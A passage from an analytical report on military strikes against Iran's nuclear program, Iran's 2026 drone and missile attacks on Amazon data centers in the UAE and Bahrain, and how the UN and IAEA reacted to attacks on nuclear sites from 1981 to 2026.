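Closing the strait also hurt the attackers in a way that missiles had not. WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026) described the war as a liability for Trump's Republican Party before the November elections because of fuel prices. The party then lost control of Congress, and many observers partly blamed the war. Iran's earlier retaliation against oil companies, banks and tourists had never done harm on that scale. In *The Jerusalem Post*'s view, the strait was Iran's main source of leverage by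 September, when Iran had few nuclear capabilities left to bargain with.

### What Iran has rebuilt

On October 27, 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 his agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" any of the damaged nuclear facilities. In July, Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) had likewise reported little movement at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. By contrast, Iran had responded quickly to Stuxnet and to the 2021 explosion.

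A satellite image of January 30, 2026, published with Murphy's article, seems to contradict Grossi. It shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. But a roof does not restore a plant without machines and a power supply, and this one may have been built so that workers could search the rubble for equipment or uranium without being watched. Grossi may have discounted it for that reason.

His statement also covers only the damaged sites. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) found more construction in 2026 at Pickaxe Mountain, which no one had bombed, than at any other time in the site's history. His latest image was from August 9, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). In late November, Trump said that the United States had seen no "real activity" there recently but would "definitely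 hit" the site if large-scale attacks resumed. Both accounts may be right if work slowed in the autumn.

Another deep site has appeared near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain and about 62 kilometers from each. The Institute for Science and International Security, which published the images, dates the first visible work to December 2025, before the second war. By November 24, 2026, the site had at least four tunnel entrances and several checkpoints, and construction was unusually fast. The institute says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook that the layout resembles Iran's missile bases, though he thought it was too early to be sure. A missile base seems more likely, since Iran has just fought two missile wars and needs places to store its missiles.

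Iran appears to have abandoned its exposed plants, at least for now, and put its effort into sites that are harder to destroy. It is unclear whether it is building a new enrichment program there or only shelters for what survived, because satellite images cannot show what is inside the sites and inspectors are not allowed in.

### The bill to leave the treaty

Iranian legislators began preparing a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the war of June 2025. On September 20, 2026, the legislator Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani submitted a proposal under the most urgent procedure, arguing that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. In November a senior colleague called withdrawal a "serious national demand," according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from Iranian state television's Press TV. On November 23 the chairman of parliament's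 national security committee said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

By early December there was no report that parliament had passed the bill. In 2020 parliament took only about a month to pass its law on enrichment over the president's objections, so the delay this time suggests that someone more powerful than the president is holding the bill back. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the national security committee, said in September that Iran would not withdraw because higher officials had instructed against it, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He himself thinks Iran should leave once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating the subject now could bring Iran further harm.

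He is an unreliable guide to Iranian policy, and suggested in 2024 that the country already had a bomb. But his reasoning about timing is sound. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, during which Iran's enemies could attack again with a better excuse. Iran gives up little by staying in while it keeps inspectors out anyway. Jafar gave Saddam similar advice in 1981, though Iraq then deceived the inspectors, whereas Iran is defying them openly. That has already led the IAEA to refer Iran to the Security Council, but membership still lets Iran say that it does not want a bomb.

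Iran can also bargain with its threat to leave the treaty. If it withdrew, it would lose that leverage and might lose the support of Russia and China, which have their own reasons for wanting the treaty to survive.

### Whether force has worked

The case that the bombing has worked is stronger than it was for Stuxnet or the assassinations. Iran had enriched uranium almost without a break since 2007. In October 2025 Grossi said Iran did not appear to be enriching, according to AP's *IAEA chief says Iran isn’t actively enriching uranium* (2025), and nothing published since shows that it has resumed. By the IAEA's estimates, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from 408.6 kilograms on May 17, 2025, to 440.9 on June 13, or about 36 kilograms a month. At that rate, Iran would have made roughly 650 kilograms more by December 2026, enough for about 15 bombs by Holdren's figures.

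That calculation assumes there would have been no deal. The two sides were negotiating when Israel attacked, and an agreement might have stopped enrichment at 60 percent without a war. It also gives every bomb equal weight. The first few matter most because they would deter an attack, and Iran already had the material for those.

The pause is also less certain than it looks, because Grossi based his October 2025 statement on satellite images. Satellites could miss a cascade running in a tunnel, and Goldston thinks a single cascade would be enough to finish the enrichment. Western intelligence agencies missed Iraq's secret program for years, and al-Kibar until it was almost complete. They have penetrated Iran much more deeply, as the killing of its leaders showed, so the Iranian government would take a serious risk by running a hidden cascade. The cascade would also need surviving centrifuges,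 and outsiders do not know how many there are.

But the attacks have also weakened the argument for stopping short of a bomb. Iran spent two decades hedging, believing that being close to a weapon would discourage an attack without provoking one, yet it was attacked twice in nine months. North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later, has suffered no comparable attack. Chatham House and Just Security warned in June 2025 that the strikes would strengthen Iranians who wanted a deterrent, and the debate over the treaty is some evidence that they were right. Ali Khamenei, who kept the program below the threshold, is now dead. He had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, though outsiders always disputed how much it constrained him.

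Still, a stronger argument for a bomb does not mean that Iran has decided to build one. The officials blocking the treaty bill presumably know the argument as well as the legislators do. In April, Iran offered to commit to not seeking nuclear weapons as part of its terms for peace. It has made such promises for decades, so this one is weak evidence, but a government that had decided to build a bomb might have wanted to stay more ambiguous.

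Force has not made Iran give up the right to enrich, either. Eslami said in April that any attempt to limit enrichment would fail. The United States may have softened its position instead. In April Trump said that there would be no enrichment, but in October Vice President JD Vance asked only for a "meaningful" reduction in capacity. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) leaves open whether he was retreating from the demand for zero or describing a first step. Iran has no known working enrichment plants, so his request makes most sense as a limit on what it may rebuild.

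## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. Iran, the target in the nuclear cases, was the attacker here, and the damage fell on an American company and the countries hosting it. Six months later, Amazon had not restored normal service. The UAE nevertheless kept building one of the world's largest AI campuses, and the United States made it easier for the UAE to buy chips.

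Iran's strikes on AWS data centers were the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the handful of companies that rent out computing on a huge scale, according to the Uptime Institute, a data center industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Smaller operators had been attacked before. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, points out that Russia and Ukraine had both treated data centers as targets.

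### The outages

AWS first said only that "objects" had struck one of its sites and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Late on March 2, it confirmed that the objects were drones. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of each other, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. The drones disabled two of the three UAE zones, more than this design allows for. The Bahrain region lost one zone.

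Several large Emirati banks, some payment companies, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem reported disruptions. Many services returned within days by moving to AWS data centers in Europe, the United States and Asia. The business news site EnterpriseAM, an AWS customer, moved its website abroad and restored missing data by hand from its own computers.

Amazon's repairs went badly. On March 3 the company said it was making progress in the UAE (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). About three weeks later a second Bahrain zone failed, according to a customer's log on IsDown's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* describes another strike on the Bahrain operation in April. On April 30 AWS said that neither the UAE region nor the Bahrain region could support customers' applications and that it had suspended billing. It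 expected repairs to take several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Nobody could confirm this at first, but Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that satellite images later showed damage to two Amazon data centers there. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already offline, so the missiles did not interrupt service, though they may have wrecked equipment Amazon still hoped to repair.

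On September 15, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Amazon said most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by using backups or copying data they could still reach. Some customers could not do this. In early September, the database company MongoDB reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' workloads in Bahrain were not running and could not be moved.

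### Why Iran attacked data centers

Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, consider it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely and that its drones could easily hit a building that large. The analysts suggest three motives, which may have worked together:

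- to impose costs, by scaring foreign companies away from the Gulf and hurting American technology firms that drive the US stock market;
- to disrupt military computing, or at least learn something about it;
- to interrupt banking, payments and other everyday services, so that ordinary people felt the war.

Iranian media mostly gave the military reason. According to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), the Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Identifying a data center's role is an odd reason to bomb it, although Iran might have learned something if an American military system had failed immediately afterward. The choice of Bahrain is also odd, because Amazon said the drone there only landed nearby. Either the drone missed, or Fars gave a motive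 for damage that Iran had not planned.

In July a spokesperson for the Guards called the Bahrain sites "a major information-processing asset of the enemy." Iran also said the missiles were retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in southwestern Iran, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran had answered an attack on a nuclear site by attacking computing infrastructure, much as its hackers had targeted Saudi Aramco and American banks in 2012. But the United States was bombing Iran every night that month, and Iran said it had also attacked air defenses and radars in Bahrain, so Darkhovin may have been only the most recent grievance.

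Iran's threats fit the economic motive better. Later in March the Guards declared American technology companies in the Gulf legitimate targets, and the Tasnim news agency published a list that included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of the new AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The campus was still under construction and did no military computing, so the threat was probably aimed at its builders and investors. As of early December there was no report that Iran had hit the site.

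### Military use of the sites

The US military uses AWS. Kahn reports that it ran Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. RUSI says AWS also hosts the Maven Smart System, which *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* describes as Palantir's system for targeting and logistics. Several news organizations reported that American forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran.

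None of this shows that the damaged buildings did military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the government keeps its sensitive workloads in facilities reserved for the United States, though he acknowledged the strikes might have affected contractors' data and "non-operational data." Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim.

RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these sites. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where each customer's work runs, and they can move that work between regions. Iran therefore had little reason to expect that the strikes would weaken its enemies' forces. This uncertainty also makes the strikes hard to defend legally. An attacker may hit a site with both civilian and military uses only if, among other conditions, the military benefit exceeds the civilian harm, and Iran could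 hardly have estimated the benefit.

### How Amazon and the governments responded

Amazon treated the attack mainly as a business problem. It told customers to move, stopped charging them and began replacing equipment. The company could afford this. Iran had damaged two of its 39 regions, and Amazon (2026) reported that AWS grew 28 percent in the first quarter, its fastest growth in 15 quarters. Amazon's shares also rallied after its second-quarter results, according to S&P Global (2026). The company stayed in the Gulf. Around the start of September it announced up to 50 megawatts of new capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, a small commitment for a company spending about $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

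The American government's clearest response was to loosen export controls. A rule published on July 14 moved the UAE into the same category as longstanding NATO allies, which let approved Emirati companies buy advanced AI chips without a license for each sale. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) interprets the rule as an attempt to rescue troubled AI investments and reward a supporter in the war. It also points to the Trump family's financial ties to the royal owner of G42, the Emirati company leading the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE had been asking for more chips well before the war, so the strikes may have affected only the timing.

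It is impossible to tell whether anyone retaliated for the data centers, because the United States was already bombing Iran. The UAE and Bahrain eventually attacked Iran too, but they had suffered far more serious harm than a cloud outage.

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the attacks started. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) had described a single 5-gigawatt campus. In September 2026, people told Reuters that the UAE was likely to spread most of that capacity across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains, and were adding drone interceptors and jamming equipment to the design. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned. Iraq had also dispersed its nuclear plants after the bombing of Osirak, and Iran built deeper underground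 after the explosions at Natanz. The UAE has less need for secrecy than either country had, since its project is legal and depends on foreign customers.

A company that sells blast-proof panels estimates that walls and shielding for servers add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. A bunker developer quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* says that building in a hardened bunker costs about twice as much as building above ground in the United States.

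Soliman argues that air defense is a practical answer, because about 95 percent of Iran's drones and 93 percent of its ballistic missiles had failed to reach a target by early May. But by his figures, 253 drones and 150 missiles got through. Hits on two sites had been enough to disable most of Amazon's UAE region.

### What happened to the planned AI data centers

No major Gulf AI project has been reported canceled because of the strikes. Most of the entries below come from Fattah and colleagues, Soliman and The Straits Times. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the first buildings in Abu Dhabi were complete. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported the missing OpenAI lease, and *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026) reported the pause by Pure Data Centre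 Group, a London developer.

| Project | Plan | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, first 200 megawatts | Online in 2026 | Two buildings finished by December; testing before operation under way |
| Abu Dhabi campus, later phases | 5 gigawatts in all, at one site | Likely to be dispersed, with some halls underground |
| OpenAI's share of the campus | 1 gigawatt | No lease signed by mid-September |
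| Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company | More than 6 gigawatts | Continuing; seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors |
| Brookfield and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund | $20 billion venture | Going ahead, as of May |
| Pure Data Centre Group, Middle East | New investment | Paused by April, after a strike damaged one of its sites |

Most of the projects that continued have government money. Private investors were more divided. Pure's chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, said that "no one's going to run into a burning building." An adviser to Gulf data center operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were going ahead almost as before and others were waiting. Some Gulf customers looked for capacity abroad. Atalan reports that Indian data centers received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks.

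The war may have erased the Gulf's main commercial advantage, speed. Connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States, according to a model described by Just Security. The model adds a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. On those assumptions, building in the UAE becomes less profitable than building in the United States. For Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year.

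Data centers in the Gulf may also struggle to find tenants after they are built. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western companies the Gulf could end up with "high-tech real estate with empty servers." OpenAI's missing lease appears to be an example, though the war may not be the main reason for it, since OpenAI had also pulled back from Stargate projects in other countries. In November OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, and Gulf funds reportedly discussed joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

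The effect of the data center strikes is hard to separate from that of the rest of the war. Iran also disrupted Gulf ports and shipping, which would have raised costs even if its drones had not hit Amazon's data centers. Some of the trouble predated the war, as American officials had been slow to approve chip exports since 2025.

### Limits of the precedent

Iran hit cloud sites that ran banks and delivery apps. It was not trying to stop an AI project, and there is no evidence that anyone was training a leading AI model at those sites. Amazon could continue its work elsewhere, and neither the United States nor the host countries lost a capability they thought their security depended on. Their mild response is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if a rival destroyed its most advanced AI project.

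The countries were also already fighting, so no government had to decide whether to go to war over a wrecked data center. After a peacetime attack, that would be the most important decision.

The strikes are more useful as evidence about rebuilding. The UAE wanted computing capacity mainly for economic reasons and could have invested elsewhere, yet it continued with the first phase and planned to make the later ones harder to hit. A government that considered AI vital to its survival would have even more reason to persist. But the UAE also had a cooperative supplier. The United States gave it easier access to chips during the war, whereas France declined to replace Osirak on Iraq's terms. A state whose supplier cut it off after an attack might not recover as easily, however determined it was.

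## How other governments and international bodies reacted, 1981 to 2026

Reactions to attacks on nuclear programs have depended more on who the attacker and the target were than on the damage, and even the harshest reaction did the attacker little harm. In 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing a single reactor, Osirak. On March 11, 2026, it voted 13 to none to condemn Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbors, which had begun eleven days earlier, but it did not condemn the American and Israeli strikes that Iran was responding to.

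### What the law says

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. It makes two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force, as it did in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and a state may defend itself against an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may also use force before the attack comes. The traditional test dates from an 1837 dispute between the United States and Britain over a ship, the *Caroline*. Spector and Cohen explain in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* that the test allows force only if an attack is imminent and nothing else can stop it.

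A preventive strike fails this test almost by definition, because the weapon does not exist yet. Begin nevertheless called the Osirak raid "anticipatory self-defense at its best." The United States moved toward his view in 2002, when its National Security Strategy argued that some weapons are dangerous enough to justify acting early, even if the time and place of an attack are uncertain. Most other governments have not accepted this argument.

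Once a war has begun, the Geneva Conventions also apply. Protocol I, a 1977 addition to them, protects nuclear power stations if an attack could release radioactivity and kill many civilians. A station can lose this protection if it directly supports military operations. The protection does not cover research reactors like Osirak or enrichment plants like Natanz. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign it.

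Diplomats in Geneva discussed a broader ban from 1980 to 1993 but never agreed on one. Pakistan and most developing countries wanted it to cover every nuclear site. The Netherlands and Sweden objected that this would legitimize weapons programs outside the NPT, and Japan proposed protecting only sites under safeguards. Two conventions adopted in 2005 outlaw damage to nuclear facilities, but both exempt armed forces in an armed conflict. A few regional agreements go further. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and African states have a similar ban.

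These gaps may be deliberate, because some influential governments want to be able to use force if inspections fail. Ordinary disagreement explains the failure in Geneva just as well. But the exemption for armed forces was deliberate, since Iraq and others had argued against it. During the Gulf War, American officials said Washington had "made no commitments" to spare nuclear facilities.

### The condemnation of 1981

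The UN Security Council gave Iraq most of what it wanted on paper after the Osirak raid, but set no deadline and no penalty. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, all 15 members, including the United States, "strongly" condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. They called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats and to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. They also considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress."

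The United States made sure that the UN Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor without imposing sanctions. Nine days before the vote, Israel's ambassador in Washington reported that Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, had said the United States would veto sanctions but support a condemnation worded like its own (Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Telegram from Washington embassy to Foreign Office*, 1981). The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had wanted to stop all military aid to Israel, but President Reagan held back only four F-16s. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, Haig's policy was to condemn Israel but "draw the line on punishment."

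Even the US hold on fighter jets for Israel may have had more to do with Egyptian pressure than with the law. *Cable from Indian Embassy Baghdad to Foreign Ministry in Delhi* (1981) reports that an Egyptian diplomat told Indian colleagues that President Anwar Sadat had insisted on the hold. It lasted just under ten weeks and grew to cover 16 aircraft, partly because Israel had also bombed Beirut. When it ended in August, Haig said the administration had not decided whether Israel had broken its agreement on the use of American weapons. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel* quotes him as saying, "It wasn't necessary to make a legal judgment."

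The dispute went on much longer at the IAEA. In September 1981 the agency's General Conference, the annual meeting of all its members, voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, to call the raid an attack on the agency itself and cut off technical assistance to Israel. That assistance was worth about $145,000 in 1980. Iraq had wanted Israel expelled, but the United States threatened to walk out and reconsider its membership. According to the U.S. State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), Iraq also rejected a European compromise that would have increased the agency's help to Iraq.

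Most Western governments condemned the raid but abstained. Speaking for the European Community, Britain argued that the IAEA could suspend a member only for persistently violating the agency's statute, which did not require Israel to accept safeguards on all its facilities (IAEA, *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting*, 1982). The argument was legally sound, but it meant that the agency could not punish a member for bombing a site that IAEA inspectors were monitoring.

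A year later Iraq asked the conference to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, this time citing Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights and Jerusalem. The vote was tied at 40 until Madagascar's delegate said he had been in the room and wanted his vote counted. Iraq won the final vote by 41 to 39, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983). The American, British and Italian delegations walked out, and the United States did not fully return to the agency until February 1983. It was the last day of the session, and Israel lost its seat only for the remainder. It stayed a member of the agency.

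In 1985 the IAEA dropped the matter of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. An Iraqi proposal to deny Israel research contracts and purchases won 41 votes to 30, short of the required two-thirds. Members then adopted a milder Nordic text, because Israel had promised not to attack nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes." Syria and Morocco objected that Israel would decide for itself which facilities were peaceful. Finland's delegate also noted that Iraq had still received no compensation, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1986).

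Israel faced very few consequences for destroying Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the raid may have done more harm to its main ally, the United States. In July 1981 American intelligence analysts judged that the raid had driven "a potential wedge" between the United States and moderate Arab governments, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*.

The condemnation did not change Israeli policy either. Begin said in 1981 that the raid would be a precedent for every future Israeli government. When Netanyahu confirmed the al-Kibar strike in March 2018, he said the policy remained consistent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike*. Fuhrmann and Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000, likewise concluded that fear of condemnation did little to deter attackers.

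### Wartime attacks that drew no condemnation

The reaction to Osirak was exceptional. Iranian jets had damaged the same research center in September 1980. No international body condemned that attack, and Iraq did not raise it.

Between 1984 and 1988, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr at least seven times. Iran appealed to the IAEA, whose head, Hans Blix, replied that the nuclear material there was not a significant hazard to the public. Iraqi diplomats meanwhile kept attention on Israel. At a 1985 conference to review the NPT, Iraq wanted to condemn Israel's raid on Osirak, and Iran wanted to add Iraq's own attacks. The delegates settled the argument by appending both complaints to the final document without endorsing either.

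In 1991 American aircraft destroyed two working research reactors at Tuwaitha. No government is known to have complained to the IAEA or the UN. The United States relied on the Security Council's authorization to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait, though it never explained how bombing reactors served that purpose. While the bombing continued, Iraq, which was by then hiding a weapons program, refused to tell the IAEA what had happened to its nuclear material.

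### The silence over al-Kibar

Israel's 2007 raid on Syria was a peacetime attack like the one on Osirak, but it drew almost no protest. Accounts differ on whether North Korea was the only state to condemn it or whether Iran and Russia did too. The head of the Arab League criticized Israel's intrusion, but Arab governments said almost nothing. Syria complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had dropped munitions on its territory, but it did not identify the target or ask the Security Council to meet.

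Secrecy explains why governments said little in the first few months after Israel's raid on Syria. Israel and the United States did not say what the target was, and Syria denied that it was nuclear. At a forum in June 2008, the Egyptian diplomat Nabil Fahmy said that governments had lacked authoritative information and would probably comment once the IAEA had investigated. But the silence continued after the United States published its evidence on April 24, 2008. The Security Council met the next day to discuss the spread of nuclear and other weapons, and according to the official summary nobody mentioned the raid. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticized Israel for using force before his inspectors could check the site, but he did not say that Israel had broken the law.

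Syria's isolation and its violation of the NPT help explain why other governments reacted mildly to Israel's strike on the al-Kibar reactor. Weitz (2007), in *Israeli Airstrike in Syria*, writes that Syria's interference in Lebanon and ties to Iran had alienated other Arab governments. Spector and Cohen suggest that many of those governments did not regret the reactor's destruction. Syria had also hidden al-Kibar, whereas Iraq had declared Osirak and accepted inspections. China, Japan, Russia and South Korea were negotiating with North Korea over its nuclear program and did not want a dispute about the help it had given Syria.

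Israel's diplomacy before each strike does not explain why it was criticized in 1981 but not in 2007. In 1981 an American official told Congress that Israel had not exhausted "all the diplomatic options," according to JTA's *Israel Defended, Criticized at House Hearings on Iraq Raid*. Israel apparently tried no diplomacy before the 2007 strike, yet it escaped criticism. The only formal consequence in the 2007 case was for Syria, which the IAEA eventually reported to the Security Council for hiding the reactor that Israel had bombed.

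### Why nobody ruled on Stuxnet or the killings

Neither the Security Council nor the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Stuxnet or the killing of Iranian scientists before 2025. No government had claimed responsibility for them, and outsiders could not check most of Iran's evidence. The European Union called the killing of one scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a criminal act but did not name a culprit.

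Iran also had a reason not to ask for a ruling on Stuxnet, since a serious complaint would have drawn attention to damage it was playing down. Lawyers disagree about when damage by malware counts as a use of force, but the peacetime killings of scientists were plainly unlawful.

Iran would have struggled to get a Security Council resolution even with proof of who was responsible. The Council was imposing sanctions on Iran for refusing to stop enrichment, and Washington could veto any text that blamed the United States or Israel.

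### Iran and the Security Council in 2025

Israel and the United States acknowledged their strikes on Iran in June 2025, and many of the targets were under safeguards, as Osirak had been. The Security Council held emergency meetings but adopted no resolution. A draft from Russia, China and Pakistan calling for a ceasefire never came to a vote. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states condemned Israel's attack, while G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

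Some specialists were as critical as diplomats had been in 1981. In *The Israeli-U.S. Strikes On Iran*, Kimball (2025) called the attacks illegal and warned that they would erode confidence in the nonproliferation system. Lawfare described the American strikes as the first on operating nuclear facilities, but this omits the reactors destroyed at Tuwaitha in 1991.

In September 2025 Iran asked the IAEA's General Conference to oppose attacks on nuclear sites under safeguards. China and Russia supported the draft resolution. The United States lobbied against it, as it had lobbied on Israel's behalf in 1981. Iran withdrew the draft before a vote.

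Iran was a less sympathetic target than Iraq had been, because the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement just before the bombing. But the US role probably mattered more. The United States could condemn Israel in 1981 while limiting the penalty, but by 2025 it had itself bombed Iran and would not vote to condemn its own attack. The only UN penalties that followed were the restored sanctions on Iran, which Russia was still contesting in June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026).

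### Resolution 2817

Most governments took no clear side when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, though more opposed the attack than supported it. France, Italy, Brazil and Turkey were among the opponents. Canada, Argentina, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia supported it. Many opponents also condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbors.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* condemned Iran's attacks on six Gulf states and Jordan "in the strongest terms," called them a breach of international law and demanded that they stop. It also condemned interference with shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain drafted the resolution, and 135 states co-sponsored it. China and Russia abstained. A Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire received four votes in favor, two against and nine abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns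 Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026).

The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had prompted Iran's attacks. Iran's ambassador called it a "blatant misuse" of the council, as AFP reported in *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). His complaint had some merit, since the council had judged only Iran's response. But the Gulf states also had a strong case, because Iran had hit homes, airports and energy plants in countries that said they were not taking part in the war.

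The council also deplored attacks on "critical civilian infrastructure." It did not mention data centers, although drones had hit Amazon's ten days earlier. The phrase probably covers commercial data centers, but Iran could argue that it doesn't cover those also used for military work.

Iran kept firing missiles and drones. By about the start of July, Bahrain had counted 808 attacks since the war began and Kuwait had counted 1,766, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026). China and Russia had meanwhile vetoed a draft that encouraged states to deter interference with shipping in the strait, leaving the council in agreement on blaming Iran but not on how to respond.

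### What made reactions mild or harsh

| Attack | Security Council | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Condemned, 15 to 0 | Condemned; aid to Israel cut |
| Iraq on Bushehr, 1984–1988 | No condemnation | No condemnation |
| United States on Iraqi sites, 1991 | Had authorized the war | No known complaint |
| Israel on al-Kibar, 2007 | No debate on the raid | Criticism from its head only |
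| Stuxnet and the killings, 2007–2020 | No resolution | No resolution |
| Israel and United States on Iran, June 2025 | Meetings, no resolution | Iranian draft withdrawn |
| Iran on Gulf states and Jordan, 2026 | Condemned, 13 to 0 | Outside its role |

Secrecy kept reactions mild in 2007 and during the covert campaign against Iran, but it cannot explain why there was no resolution in June 2025, when both attackers announced what they had done.

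Death tolls explain little about how strongly other governments and international bodies reacted. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, which killed 11 people, but the raid on al-Kibar killed at least ten and drew almost no condemnation. When the council adopted Resolution 2817, Iran's ambassador said that American and Israeli strikes had killed more than 1,348 civilians, but the resolution did not mention those deaths.

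The reactions match the target's international standing more closely. Iraq in 1981 had friends in the Arab world and a clean record with the IAEA, and it campaigned hard for a condemnation. Syria in 2007 was isolated and had broken its commitments. Iran had few friends when Iraq was bombing Bushehr in the 1980s, and at most a handful of firm supporters in 2025. An attack during a war also draws less notice, because other governments care more about ending the fighting.

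Economic harm to other countries helps explain why so many states co-sponsored Resolution 2817. Closing Hormuz raised energy prices far from the Gulf, and the resolution cites the damage to trade and the world economy. The bombing of Osirak, al-Kibar and Natanz caused no comparable losses. The Gulf states are important suppliers and customers for China and Russia, which may be why neither used its veto to protect Iran. But neither country accepted the later draft on shipping, despite the economic harm.

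Having a powerful protector mattered most when governments moved from blaming an attacker to punishing it. The United States shielded Israel from sanctions in 1981, and its veto protected both countries in 2025 and 2026.

### Whether condemnation changed what the target did

Iraq still sought a bomb after its diplomatic success in 1981. Saddam recalled Jafar in September, the same month the IAEA cut off aid to Israel. Resolution 487 may have made the secret program easier to hide, because it recorded the IAEA's testimony that safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily.

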